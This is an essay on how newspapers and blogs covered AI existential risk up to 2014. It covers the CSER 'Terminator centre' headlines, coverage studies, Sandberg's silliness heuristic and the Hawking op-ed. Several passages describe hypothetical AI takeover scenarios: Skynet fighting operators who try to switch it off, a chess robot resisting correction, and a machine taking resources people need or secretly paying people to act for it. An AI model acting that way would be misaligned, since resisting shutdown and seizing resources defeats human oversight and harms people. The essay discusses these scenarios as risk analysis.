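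LessWrong members discussed Price's New York Times article in a thread called *NYT Article about Existential Risk from AI*. The member who posted the link found nothing in it new to the site, but was interested to see the subject getting mainstream attention. Another called it one of the few mainstream articles to convey that an AI can be dangerous without being malicious, and praised Price for leaving out the Terminator and Asimov's laws of robotics. A third noticed that the article used an automated IKEA furniture factory in place of the paperclip machine.

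The readers' comments under Price's essay annoyed LessWrong members much more. The member who had posted the link complained that foolish comments were collecting votes, that no LessWrong member had commented, and that this was how the public forms its opinions. Members tried to remedy this by writing better comments. One added a short note mentioning FHI and the Singularity Institute, and another posted a draft on LessWrong and asked for edits before submitting it. Bruns would call this gatewatching, though on a very small scale.

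The news peg in October 2013 was *Our Final Invention*, a new book by the documentary film-maker James Barrat. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, wrote about it on *The New Yorker*'s website. He took from Barrat the argument about the chess robot, which Omohundro had published more than five years earlier.

Other outlets also covered Barrat's book. Seth Baum reviewed it in Scientific American under the book's own title, *Our Final Invention*. He rated a major AI event as much more probable than a major asteroid impact, and argued that since NASA and others take asteroids seriously, AI deserved far more attention than it was getting. On the website of KCRW, a public radio station in California, Matt Miller recommended the book and told his audience that the people worried about AI "aren't cranks", naming Tallinn and Rees. He also gave a slightly stronger version of Tallinn's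 remark in the taxi, in which Tallinn thought AI more likely to kill him than cancer or heart disease.

In Mountain Beltway's *A conversation with James Barrat* (2017), an interview on a geology blog, Barrat said that he wrote his book because the public was not discussing the dangers of AI. He had come to the subject years earlier through a film, for which he interviewed Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the novelist Arthur C. Clarke. Kurzweil and Brooks were relaxed about sharing the planet with machines smarter than people. Clarke was less relaxed, because he thought people steer the future only because they are the smartest creatures on the planet. Barrat chose a book because a good discussion of AI contains too much information for a film. A book was probably also the best choice for getting press coverage, because newspapers and magazines regularly discuss new books but have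 no regular place for an argument that people have been having on blogs since 2008.

The argument mostly reached these publications through outside contributors who took it seriously: Joy, Price and Marcus. Of the staff writers, Markoff covered a meeting and Grossman wrote about one man. The two essays closest to the forums' version also ran online, where Mr. Gates's problem of limited space hardly exists. Five articles are too few to prove a pattern, but online publication seems a likely way in for a subject that editors were unsure about.

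### What stayed on the forums

None of the five articles covered the forums' disputes in those years about the speed of self-improvement, confinement, safety proofs and tool AI. A June 2008 special report on the singularity in *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine for engineers, came closest. The report, published five months before Hanson's main debate with Yudkowsky, included an essay by Hanson on how intelligent machines might speed up economic growth.

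An editor would have had good reason to pass over the rest. A reader can't follow an argument about tool AI without already knowing why anyone is afraid of an agent, and until 2013 the large publications had barely explained that. Galtung and Ruge's point about subjects staying in the news also applies in reverse, because a subject that has never been in the news needs an introductory article before it can have a second one about the details. Karnofsky's criticism of the Singularity Institute was important to its donors, but a newspaper reader in 2012 had never heard of the institute and had no reason to care what a charity evaluator thought of it.

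The topics that editors accepted needed much less explanation. Everybody knows what it means to live forever, and a famous inventor who expects to do so interests even readers who think he is wrong. This coverage hurt the forums, because someone who knew of the singularity only from *Time* would have associated it with life extension and vitamin pills, and might well have carried that impression over to a later article about risk.

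### How much coverage there was

Communication researchers have counted AI articles in several ways and consistently found very few from before about 2014. Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, searched *USA Today*, *The New York Times*, the *Los Angeles Times*, the *New York Post* and *The Washington Post* for the phrase "artificial intelligence" between January 2009 and September 2018. They reported 2,485 articles, although their figures for the separate papers add up to only 2,211. *The New York Times* supplied 1,475 of them, so the study largely reflects that paper's coverage.

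Chuan and colleagues then drew 399 articles at random, in proportion to how many each newspaper had published each year, and three graduate students coded them. The yearly totals below are calculated from the counts and percentages they gave for each year's most common topic. For example, the most common topic in 2009 had two articles, which made up half of that year's sample, so the sample had four articles.

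| | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles in the sample | 4 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 24 | 67 | 123 | 142 |

Thirty-three articles, about 8 per cent of the sample, date from the five years up to 2013, and 83 per cent date from 2016 or later. The most common main topic was entertainment, such as robot dogs, in 2010 and 2011, and business in every later year except 2015.

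Fast and Horvitz (2016) collected everything *The New York Times* published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than three million articles, for *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. Interest in AI fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and climbed steeply from late 2009. In their HackerNoon summary of the study, *Long-term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, they reported that the share of the newspaper's articles discussing AI was more than four times as large in 2016 as in 2009.

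Fast and Horvitz said the cause of the rise in coverage was unclear, but noted that it followed new successes with neural networks and Markoff's front-page story about Asilomar. Horvitz had chaired the panel behind that meeting, so he was not a neutral judge of its importance. Products that improved every year are a far more plausible cause of seven years of growing coverage than a single news story.

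### The small share about losing control

Fast and Horvitz collected every *Times* paragraph containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", a little over 8,000. For each one, they paid three people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to rate how pessimistic or optimistic it was about the future of AI and tick which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed. One concern on the list was that humans lose control of powerful AI systems, with Skynet, the computer in the Terminator films, as an example.

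A paragraph counted as expressing a concern if at least one of the three readers ticked that concern. Fast and Horvitz checked this rule against their own reading of the paragraphs about military uses and found that about one label in five was wrong. Requiring two readers to tick the concern removed the mistakes but missed 41 per cent of the real cases, so they kept the looser rule.

Even so, they found only 231 mentions of losing control of AI in thirty years, fewer than eight a year in a newspaper that published roughly 100,000 articles annually. If the labels were wrong as often as the military ones, the real number was below 190. But the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study. The total number of AI articles also rose, so the number that mentioned losing control grew even faster than the share.

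Other counts give much higher shares, mainly because they measured something else. Chuan and colleagues coded "threat" as the main topic of 34 of their 399 articles, or 8.5 per cent, but two thirds of their sample comes from 2017 and 2018, and the topic was most common in 2018. Obozintsev (2018), in *From Skynet to Siri*, a master's thesis at the University of Delaware, found what she called the Pandora's box frame, which stresses the dangers of runaway science, in 33 per cent of news items. She looked at 64 items from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post*, *USA Today* and CNN between 2007 and 2017, all with "artificial intelligence" in the headline or opening. That excludes articles that mention AI only in passing, which are less likely to discuss its dangers. The frame was also broad enough to include automated weapons and Elon Musk's prediction that AI would cause a third world war.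 Her two coders agreed on it only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

The figure from Fast and Horvitz is the best guide to the period before 2014, because their study covers all of it and includes a category for loss of control. But the figure overstates how often the press discussed AI risk, because a paragraph about a robot running amok in a factory or a film could be counted in the same category as one about human extinction.

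### Tone and detail

Coverage was mainly positive. Fast and Horvitz found two to three times as many optimistic articles as pessimistic ones over thirty years, and both kinds increased after 2009. Chuan and colleagues coded most articles from before 2015 as positive or mixed. In Obozintsev's sample, 43 of the 64 items (67 per cent) presented AI as social progress, although the thesis gives the figure as 57 per cent.

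Studies with other samples mostly agree. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) summarises several of them, including one by Garvey and Maskal that found mostly positive reporting from 1956 to 2018. It also describes an automated analysis of *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo* from 2010 to 2021, in which the tone became more critical over time. That analysis searched for mentions of biased data, surveillance, cybercrime and disinformation. The growing criticism therefore concerns harms that AI was already causing, and it doesn't show that these publications wrote more about superintelligence.

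Frightening articles were a small part of what editors printed about AI in these years, though readers may well remember them better than articles about search engines. This evidence does not support the common complaint that the press spent the period frightening people about AI. However, an average for tone cannot show whether the few articles about AI risk explained it well, and the paid readers in the *Times* study agreed on whether a paragraph was optimistic or pessimistic only 70 per cent of the time.

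Chuan and colleagues scored how specifically each article discussed the risks and benefits it mentioned. Articles were fairly specific about misuse, job losses and privacy, more so than about any benefit, but much vaguer about threats to human existence and AI running out of control. A reporter can describe a worker who has lost a job, but the case for extinction needs a step-by-step argument, which the scores suggest few articles gave.

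The same study helps to explain why pegs were so important. Most of the articles (61 per cent) presented AI through a particular case or event, such as a product launch. Articles about threats more often took a general approach, which made it harder to justify running them on any given day. Reporters quoted people from companies in 65 per cent of the articles and scientists in 29 per cent, although scientists had a larger share between 2009 and 2012. A company announcing a product gives a reporter an event and someone to quote about it. For most of this period nobody was doing the same for AI risk, apart from a few people who had written books or founded institutes.

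Obozintsev also tested how the frames affected readers. She made four versions of a *New York Times* article about software that recognises emotions, describing its benefits, its dangers, both or neither. In March 2018, 176 students each read one version and answered questions about it. Neither frame had an effect by itself. Students who read the version with both felt somewhat more hopeful and enthusiastic, but their fears and their opinions about AI did not measurably change.

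That result is weak evidence. Obozintsev tested many outcomes, so one effect that would arise by chance about three times in a hundred is not surprising. The dangers in her article were insurers and employers spying on people's moods. The experiment still shows that an alarming paragraph doesn't automatically alarm its readers, which is a reason to be careful about inferring public opinion from newspaper archives. Fast and Horvitz found some evidence that news coverage and public opinion are connected. They trained a program on their labelled paragraphs and ran it on posts about AI from 2010 to 2015 on the discussion site Reddit. Mentions of losing control of AI rose there much as they did in the *Times*. But Reddit users may have taken the idea from the newspaper, or both may have taken it from the same films, books and famous people.

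### Rejections that nobody recorded

All these studies count what editors printed. White could study rejection because Mr. Gates kept what he discarded. No editor is known to have done that for articles about AI, and newspaper databases do not include rejected proposals. The 33 articles from 2009 to 2013 in the sample of Chuan and colleagues therefore cannot show whether editors turned away hundreds of pieces about AI risk or were never offered any.

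Tegmark (2017) described one rejected article in *Life 3.0*, published just after this period. He wrote the opinion article in 2014 with Stephen Hawking, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the Nobel prize-winning physicist Frank Wilczek. *The New York Times* and many other American newspapers turned it down. Tegmark then posted it on his blog at the *Huffington Post*, an online newspaper, where he didn't need an editor's approval. The site's founder, Arianna Huffington, wrote that she was "thrilled to have it" and would put it at the top of the site.

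The rejections do not prove that newspapers were closed to the subject. Tegmark gave no reasons for them, and opinion editors at large papers turn down most of what they receive, including articles by well-known people. The *Times* had also run Price's essay on the same danger the year before. Tegmark's account does show that a very famous physicist and a leading AI researcher could not be sure of getting the argument into an American newspaper in early 2014. But by then a refusal could matter little, because the authors needed only one willing editor and found her online.

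In an interview with Mountain Beltway, Barrat explained why he wrote *Our Final Invention* and mentioned no trouble getting it published, but the interviewer did not ask about that. The editors who handled the five articles have left no well-known explanation of why they chose them. The articles' news pegs are therefore inferences from their content and timing. An editor may have had another reason, such as liking the writer's previous work.

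Tegmark offers evidence that some concerns about AI never reached editors. Many of the AI researchers he knew who had some concern about the risks hesitated to say so because they feared looking like alarmists who were afraid of technology. This fits White's figures for science news, which Mr. Gates ran little of mainly because little reached him. Tegmark was describing his own acquaintances, so the total number of researchers who kept quiet is unknown. But a reporter who asked several AI professors in 2010 about human extinction could easily have heard that none of them was worried, which would have been an honest reason to drop the story.

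## How headlines and pictures turned AI risk into a Terminator story

Researchers who kept quiet about AI risk were afraid of looking foolish, and press coverage in November 2012 gave them some reason to be. The University of Cambridge announced a plan for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and within two days Google News listed 119 sources covering it. Several called CSER a "Terminator centre", after Arnold Schwarzenegger's killer robot in the 1984 film *The Terminator*. The press release and many of the articles survive, and comparing them shows who added the Terminator and what the coverage left out.

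### From the press release to the headlines

In its release, the University of Cambridge listed biotechnology, nanotechnology, extreme climate change "and even artificial intelligence" as possible threats to human survival. Most of the release was about AI, although the word "even" makes it sound like an afterthought. The release began with I. J. Good's 1965 prediction of an "ultra-intelligent machine", mentioned that Good later advised Stanley Kubrick on the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and quoted Huw Price on a possible "Pandora's box" moment. It did not mention the Terminator. Reporters who led with intelligent machines were following the university's emphasis, but they added the killer robot themselves.

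Price also used gorillas to explain in the release how a machine could be dangerous without being hostile. Gorillas are dying out because people control their habitat and arrange it to suit themselves, which people can do without hating gorillas.

The Associated Press, an American news agency, kept this point in a report of under 400 words, so lack of space doesn't explain why other outlets did worse. In *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*, Hui (2012) quoted Price's worry about "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us". She added that computers might direct resources towards their own goals, much as people have used up what other animals need. Her only film reference was to HAL, the computer in *2001*.

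BBC News' *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* had a picture of the Terminator and a short description of Skynet, the military computer that starts the war in the films. The BBC named four dangers that CSER would study (biotechnology, artificial life, nanotechnology and climate change) but left out AI, the subject of its headline. It also said the scientists thought it "dangerous" to dismiss concerns about a robot uprising, though the mention of an uprising was the BBC's own. In Hui's fuller quotation, Price said that dismissing the concerns was dangerous because nobody knew how serious the risks were or when they might arrive. Near the end, the BBC did print Price's remark about machines that are not malicious, so readers who got that far found a correct explanation that contradicted the headline.

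*The Register*, a British technology site, chose the headline "Cambridge boffins fear 'Pandora's Unboxing' and RISE of the MACHINES". A LessWrong member, betterthanwell (2012), in *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines*, called the story quite typical. In the release, Price had repeated Jaan Tallinn's remark that in his pessimistic moments he felt more likely to die from AI than from cancer or heart disease. *The Register*'s article fairly reported this as something Tallinn sometimes feels. The line under its headline dropped that qualification, applied the claim to the reader and replaced AI with robots: "You're more likely to die from robots than cancer".

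The *Daily Mail* put "Terminator centre" in its headline. Fox News ran *'Terminator center' to open at Cambridge University*, a story from the British tabloid *The Sun*, with two film stills. The story began by saying that scientists would study threats from robots, but two sentences later it listed the subjects as AI, climate change, nuclear war and rogue biotechnology. Even this version included the central point of the argument, quoting Price's fear of losing control of the planet to intelligences "that are simply indifferent to us", though the pictures suggested something else.

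Many outlets worked from each other's articles, and repeated mistakes help to trace the connections. Hui misspelled Tallinn's first name as "Jann", and The Independent's *Will machines kill mankind?* has the same misspelling, along with one of her quotations. The university wrongly said that Good's famous paper appeared in *New Scientist* rather than the book series *Advances in Computers*. India's Millennium Post repeated that mistake in *Cambridge University set to open centre for 'terminator studies'* (2012), an agency report based on the *Daily Mail*. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre* (2012) credited the BBC and added the words "Terminator style". SiliconANGLE's *Center For Study Of Existential Risk To Assess "Terminator" Threat* (2012) repeated the BBC's four dangers in a slightly different order and, like the BBC, left out AI, the only danger related to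 the film.

### Eight Terminators in sixteen stories

On 26 November the LessWrong member betterthanwell posted links there to 16 of the stories. The member had not heard of CSER an hour earlier, although Luke Muehlhauser had announced it on the same site in April. Another member, Manfred, found that eight of the stories had a picture from the Terminator films and 11 mentioned the Terminator in the text. *New Scientist*'s *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction* (Coghlan, 2012) was the only one with no Terminator picture and no mention of HAL or Schwarzenegger, but it still put "robots that escape our control" first among the dangers.

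Manfred's count is small and informal. One person did it for a blog comment, and nobody is known to have repeated it. The 16 stories were chosen by betterthanwell and came from technology blogs as well as newspapers. Even in a random sample, eight pictures in 16 stories would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters. The copying adds to the uncertainty because the 16 stories did not come from 16 independent decisions. The count is good evidence that the picture was common, but too weak to estimate what share of stories used it.

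Writers did not always choose the Terminator reference themselves. *The Guardian* published a short piece by Martin Rees that contained no science fiction, and one LessWrong reader pointed out that the film appeared only in the heading. Rees was an odd person to present as a robot expert, because he considered biological dangers the most serious.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then project manager at FHI, joined LessWrong to comment on the coverage. He said that CSER had run a "well-orchestrated" media campaign, which was now over. The centre needed the publicity because it had no employees yet and was still looking for its first funding. He was pleased that newspapers were printing the term "existential risk" at all.

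Rees also took the pictures calmly. In an interview for *On the Media*, a WNYC Studios radio programme, he said that robots from films had given the press "all the ingredients of a good story", and that he was amazed by the generally positive response to a big newspaper article about CSER. The presenter, Brooke Gladstone, admitted that she had fallen for the story too. Rees added that the risks journalists find most appealing may be the least likely, and that he wanted academics to work out which risks deserved attention.

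Meanwhile, robots crowded out CSER's other subjects. The journalist Wendy Grossman described this in *Robot wars* (2012), an instalment of her weekly column net.wars. A Russian radio station had invited her to a half-hour discussion about the new centre, and the discussion concentrated on killer robots, although she thought synthetic biology was a much more immediate danger. She suspected that people instinctively think things that move by themselves are more intelligent than things that don't. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner seems cleverer than a dishwasher, though she thought it wasn't. If she was right, editors would have had trouble interesting readers in a dangerous computer that doesn't move, even without the Terminator films.

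FHI was unhappy with a *Sunday Times* story for a different reason. Ó hÉigeartaigh called it "a bit unfortunate" and wrote that his colleagues were not too impressed by the journalist's work. The journalist, Bryan Appleyard, had interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, who told him "You would not kill a baby". Appleyard took this to mean that a programmer could easily give a machine such a rule, and he called Yudkowsky's understanding of morality simplistic. MIRI replied in *Once again, a reporter thinks our positions are the opposite of what they are* (2012) that it had been calling this extremely difficult for ten years, because human values are more complex than people realise. Appleyard also praised Price for the idea that human minds occupy only a tiny corner of the range of possible minds, though Yudkowsky had used almost the same image in a paper he wrote in 2005. When MIRI told Appleyard about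 the mistake, he denied making one.

The institute's earlier writing supports its side of this dispute. Appleyard's error also had nothing to do with films, so better pictures would have fixed only some of the coverage's problems.

### The silliness heuristic

Anders Sandberg, a researcher at FHI, collected the CSER headlines on Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, and used them to explain why he thought such coverage did harm. People judge from the surface of a message whether it is worth considering, he argued, and dismiss it if it looks silly. He called this the silliness heuristic and divided silliness into four kinds:

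- **Epistemic:** the claim looks absurd, very improbable or unsupported by credible experts.
- **Practical:** it would make no difference to the listener whether the claim is true.
- **Social:** considering the claim would make the listener look foolish or associate them with low-status people and ideas.
- **Political:** the claim has few supporters, seems harmful to discuss, or offends something the listener's community holds sacred.

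A reader asked how this differed from the absurdity heuristic, an existing name for rejecting whatever sounds bizarre. Sandberg answered that absurdity covers mainly the epistemic kind. The social kind matters most for the Terminator pictures. A professor can't learn from them whether machines could escape control, but can infer what colleagues might think of anyone who studies the question. A serious idea that resembles a silly one is also treated as silly.

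Sandberg accepted that the heuristic filters out a lot of nonsense. He expected most of his readers to refuse to spend anything on research into the dangers of summoning demons. But he thought most people would happily pay for a better estimate if astronomers disagreed about whether a large asteroid would hit the Earth. He thought many people put AI in the same category as demons without checking whether experts disagreed about it. Their intuitions came from ordinary experience, which doesn't include machines smarter than people.

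He also described how pictures feed back into reporting. An editor looks for an attention-grabbing angle, such as staid old Cambridge investigating wild threats from the future, and then for an image readers already know. For machines gone wrong, that is the Terminator, whatever the researchers have said. Other outlets copy the story and distort it a little further each time. People, including journalists, then take their idea of the subject from these stories, and the process starts again.

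The CSER coverage fits the first three steps closely. The last step is plausible, but Sandberg offered no evidence for it, and confirming it would require knowing where later reporters got their ideas.

His first step also shows a problem with CSER's plan. Price acknowledged in the university's release that the subject sounded like science fiction, and he hoped Cambridge's prestige would make it respectable. But the story appealed so much to tabloids because of the contrast between an 800-year-old university and killer robots.

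Sandberg considered four ways for researchers to avoid looking silly, and found a problem with each. They could be boring, and describe their work as "Reducing the risk of intelligence excursions", but then both newspapers and funders would ignore it. They could talk only to important people, but these people use the same heuristic and are often more sensitive than others to social and political silliness. They could play down whatever sounds radical, but that would remove the main reason for doing the research, and they would soon be spending their time trying to silence colleagues who mentioned the radical parts. He preferred the fourth, building up slowly from one sensible claim to the next, which was roughly what the forums had been doing for years, but in many cases this could take a lifetime, and it doesn't fit in a soundbite.

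The heuristic did not stop everyone. By the summer of 2013 Stephen Hawking, the geneticist George Church and the philosopher David Chalmers had joined CSER's advisory board. But they could ask the founders what they meant, without having to rely on a headline.

### What the picture got wrong

In the Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, Max Tegmark later described the errors in articles with a headline about Hawking and the rise of robots, usually accompanied by a picture of an evil-looking robot with a weapon. He joked that these articles were rather impressive because they summed up so concisely the scenario that AI researchers don't worry about. He thought they combined three misconceptions, about consciousness, evil and robots.

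A machine doesn't need to be conscious to be dangerous. Being hit by a driverless car is just as harmful if the car feels nothing. A heat-seeking missile behaves as if it had the goal of hitting its target, whether or not it experiences anything. Tegmark used this example to answer some people who infer that an unconscious machine can't have goals.

Tegmark worried that a machine very good at reaching its goals would be a problem if those goals conflicted with ours. It wouldn't have to be evil, just as people who build a hydroelectric dam don't hate the ants whose nest they flood. It wouldn't need a robot body either, because with an internet connection it could make money on financial markets and pay people to do things for it without their knowing what they were helping with.

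All three misconceptions appear in the CSER coverage. The BBC explained that Skynet "gained self-awareness", Fox called it "genocidal", and nearly all the articles had robots. But the same articles quoted Price on machines that are indifferent to people, so their reporters had not simply misunderstood him. The problem was more that they combined his argument with pictures of the Terminator, which show a body and a threatening expression because indifference is hard to show in a picture.

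Editors had few alternatives. In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner pointed out that real history offers very few comparisons for AGI, and he was surprised that people didn't mention the Terminator more often.

Researchers kept objecting for years. In 2015, Stuart Armstrong of FHI published a list of myths about AI risk after being quoted in articles he called somewhat misleading. He wrote that the threat came from a machine's intelligence, not from its ability to "clank around slowly with an Austrian accent". He thought most of the danger came from machines that were indifferent to people or only partly nice. He also objected to exaggeration, denying that people like him were certain of doom, wanted to stop AI research, or believed that AI was coming soon.

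A critic of MIRI and FHI replied to each item on the list. He considered the Terminator item a straw man, since journalists used the picture as an "Eyeball Magnet" and nobody took it for a claim about AI. His point about certainty was better, because Steve Omohundro had written that, without special precautions, harmful behaviour "will occur" in machines with goals. That is a much stronger claim than Armstrong's, which was that the risk was too large to ignore. Reporters who made the argument sound certain could have got that impression from its proponents.

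The AI researcher Stuart Russell eventually refused to give interviews unless the journalist promised not to illustrate them with a Terminator. He explained this to Danny Fortson, who interviewed him for *The Times* in London about his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Fortson admitted that the paper had recently put a Terminator robot on its review of the book. He also noted that Russell had helped make *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film in which swarms of tiny drones hunt down students and politicians. The film was consistent with Russell's rule because it was about autonomous weapons, which really are built to kill people, but he clearly did not object to frightening pictures in general.

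### The argument that the comparison is fair

Most people who wrote about AI risk wanted the comparisons to *The Terminator* to stop. In 2022, a blogger writing as skluug defended the comparison in the essay *AI Risk is like Terminator; Stop Saying it's Not*, arguing that people worry about AI because it may become more powerful than humans and may not share their goals, and that Skynet is a believable villain for the same reasons.

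Part of the essay corrects what critics remember about the films. The journalist Kelsey Piper complained in 2021 of stories in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity", and Yudkowsky made a similar complaint in 2018 about machines that spontaneously turn nasty. In the first film, though, a soldier from the future explains that Skynet "saw all people as a threat" and decided to exterminate them. In *Terminator 2* (1991), its operators panic at how fast it is learning and try to switch it off, and it fights back. Neither explanation mentions hatred, and Skynet acts to protect itself, much as Omohundro's chess robot does.

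The essay suggested that advocates rejected the Terminator comparison mainly because they did not want to sound crazy. It argued that this was dishonest and also bad tactics, since a listener who hears that AI risk is nothing like the Terminator, and then that machines may exterminate humanity, will wonder what the difference is.

The journalist Matthew Yglesias, whose interview with Piper had prompted the essay, agreed with it in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, except about the androids. He thought that somebody who saw the films twenty years ago mostly remembers Schwarzenegger shooting people and will take the comparison to mean that. The relevant part is Skynet's decision to start a nuclear war, which happens offscreen. On LessWrong, betterthanwell had made the same distinction in 2012, calling the humanoid killer wholly implausible but a Skynet that launches the missiles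 "not completely far-fetched".

The first two films match some parts of the AI risk argument much better than others:

| Part of the argument | In the films |
|---|---|
| The machine becomes more intelligent than people | Skynet is "a new order of intelligence", but people fight it on fairly equal terms |
| Its goals differ from ours | Skynet runs American defence and turns on everyone; nobody states exactly what its goal is |
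| It resists anyone who tries to switch it off | Skynet attacks when its operators try to "pull the plug" |
| It takes resources that people need | Missing, because Skynet kills people for being a threat |
| It need not be conscious | Skynet becomes self-aware shortly before it attacks |
| It need not have a body | Skynet starts the war with missiles and sends androids later |

The essay concedes that the machines never do anything particularly clever, which slightly understates Skynet's intelligence. In the second film, Skynet fires at Russia because it knows that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies in the United States. That plan needs no robots and gets people to do the killing, so it is closer to Tegmark's account of the danger than anything in the pictures.

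A bigger problem with the Terminator comparison is that it leaves out resources. *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (Price, 2013) described the main worry as "dumb optimizers", such as an automated furniture factory that works out how to increase its output enormously by taking over things people need to survive. Such a factory would kill people even if nobody had given it weapons or threatened it. Someone who knew only Skynet might reasonably conclude that AI is safe under those conditions.

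Yglesias also had to guess Skynet's goal. He supposed that its makers had told it to eliminate threats and that it applied the instruction too widely. The dialogue he quoted contains no such instruction, but his reading is sensible and would make the film a good illustration of a badly chosen goal.

He thought the films were better on politics. The heroine of *Terminator 2* tries to prevent the disaster by destroying the research behind Skynet, but the third film reveals that she has only delayed it, because competing armed forces will keep building such systems. Yglesias concluded that blowing up a laboratory would not work and that somebody had to find out how to build a safe superintelligence. This is close to Omohundro's remedy, although a viewer who stopped after the second film would probably conclude that destroying the research was the solution.

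On balance, Skynet is a useful comparison in conversation, where the speaker can add that the androids don't matter. A LessWrong reader described doing this in 2012, starting with the Terminator and moving through drones and Skynet to AGI. A newspaper picture can't include that qualification, and it shows the android because Skynet has no face. The BBC's 2012 story referred to Skynet in its text but pictured the android.

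### Whether the pictures changed readers' minds

Critics of the pictures disagreed about their effect on readers. Sandberg feared that they made a real danger look ridiculous, while researchers in BBC News' *Why Terminator*, published in 2019, feared that the films lent credibility to an unreal one. Yoshua Bengio, who later became prominent for warning about AI risk, told the BBC that superintelligent machines were very far off and that people should worry more about how humans abuse AI. Joanna Bryson, who studies AI ethics, wanted newspapers to show the office cubicles where people develop the technology. The article itself had a Terminator picture and ended with a question to readers about whether they would have clicked without one.

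The films' defenders had a partial precedent. The philosopher Toby Ord credited the 1998 asteroid films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* with helping to win political support for work on asteroids. But astronomers had also recently watched a comet hit Jupiter, so the films weren't solely responsible. Political scientists writing for Good Authority noted that campaigners against autonomous weapons deliberately say "killer robots" to draw attention to a complicated issue. Neither example involves persuading people that an indifferent machine could be dangerous, which is harder to convey in a film or a slogan.

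Communication researchers later tested the effect of pictures in a nationally representative online survey experiment. Each participant got a text that framed AI as social progress, as a Pandora's box, as both or as neither, and one of four image treatments: virtual assistants, personal robots, menacing AIs from films, or no image. The pictures did not change support for AI by themselves, but they could when combined with a framed text. Obozintsev could not have detected this in an earlier student experiment, which varied only the text.

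Newspapers nearly always run a picture with a headline and an article, so the combined effect is the relevant one for them. The experiment doesn't settle the disagreement between Sandberg and the researchers in the BBC's article, because it measured support for AI, and a reader could turn against AI and still laugh at the idea of extinction. Testing Sandberg's claim would require giving people the same explanation of AI risk with and without a Terminator, then asking whether the risk deserved research.

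Researchers' beliefs about the pictures may themselves have affected coverage. According to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, many computer scientists complain in private that coverage is relentlessly negative and obsessed with killer robots, although studies of the coverage do not find it mostly negative. One research team named this belief "Terminator Syndrome". The team measured tone with a program that scores only words, so its results don't show that the pictures were harmless. But the team worried most that scientists who blame the press for public fear may stop engaging with journalists, who would then have to quote other people.

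## Why famous outsiders became the voices of AI risk

From 2014, journalists writing about AI risk often quoted people famous for something else. Stephen Hawking was a physicist, Elon Musk ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and Bill Gates had co-founded Microsoft. None of them did AI research or had helped to develop the argument on the forums.

Quoting a famous person saved reporters time. They could confirm in a minute that Musk had posted a warning about AI, and a story saying so would be accurate even if the warning was wrong. Assessing the warning could take days and required finding AI researchers who had thought about the question and were willing to discuss it.

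Fame also helps an idea get past Sandberg's silliness heuristic, because reporters don't look silly for repeating what Musk or Hawking thinks. The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk* (August 2014) said it would be easy to dismiss Musk's comments as too much science fiction if they had not come from such a prominent inventor and entrepreneur. East Idaho News' *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014) admitted that the idea seemed far-fetched, but justified the story by adding that "when Elon Musk talks about the future, the world listens".

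### Four authors and one name in the headline

In April 2014 the *Huffington Post* published *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014), an article by Hawking, Max Tegmark, Stuart Russell and Frank Wilczek that several American newspapers had turned down. Its news peg was *Transcendence*, a film starring Johnny Depp that opened that weekend. The article said the film made it tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction, and that doing so was potentially "our worst mistake ever". The peg was awkward because it tied the subject to science fiction, the association the four wanted readers to drop.

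The article is a little over 500 words long and contains about half of the AI risk argument. Hawking, Tegmark and colleagues (2014) wrote that no physical law prevents particles from computing better than they do in a human brain. They added that machines of superhuman intelligence could keep improving their own design, as I. J. Good had realised in 1965. Those points cover the claims that AGI is possible and that it could exceed human ability. They also imagined such machines outsmarting financial markets and developing weapons people can't understand. They wrote that the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether anybody can control it.

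"Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines", a 2014 Huffington Post article by Stephen Hawking and three other scientists, does not explain why a machine's goals might differ from ours or why it would resist correction. The closest it comes is a joke. If a superior alien civilisation sent a text message saying that it would arrive in a few decades, people would not simply reply that they would leave the lights on, yet this was roughly how they were treating AI. The joke conveys how few people were preparing. But aliens in films usually have motives of their own, so a reader who relied on the joke to understand the danger would probably have imagined an invasion.

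On 1 May a British newspaper ran almost the same text as The Independent's *Stephen Hawking*. In this version the film was now "playing in cinemas", the aliens sent a message instead of a text message, and the last sentence no longer mentioned "scientists, industrialists and generals". The blogger Eugene Wei had copied out the original ending in *We should take Skynet seriously*, and his heading named the *Terminator* computer, which the article never mentions.

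The biggest change was in the headline. The Independent put Hawking's name first, followed by a sentence in quotation marks, ending "are we taking AI seriously enough?", that appears nowhere in the article. The line underneath credited "a group of leading scientists", but the picture showed only Hawking. Readers had to reach the biographies at the end to learn who the others were and that only Russell was a computer scientist.

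Others also picked out the names that suited them. CSER's *Complacency in the face of AI risk* credited the article to three CSER advisers, Tegmark, Russell and Hawking, together with Wilczek. MIT News named only Tegmark, though Wilczek was also an MIT professor. In October, The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’* called it Hawking's essay and said it had started arguments about robots enslaving people.

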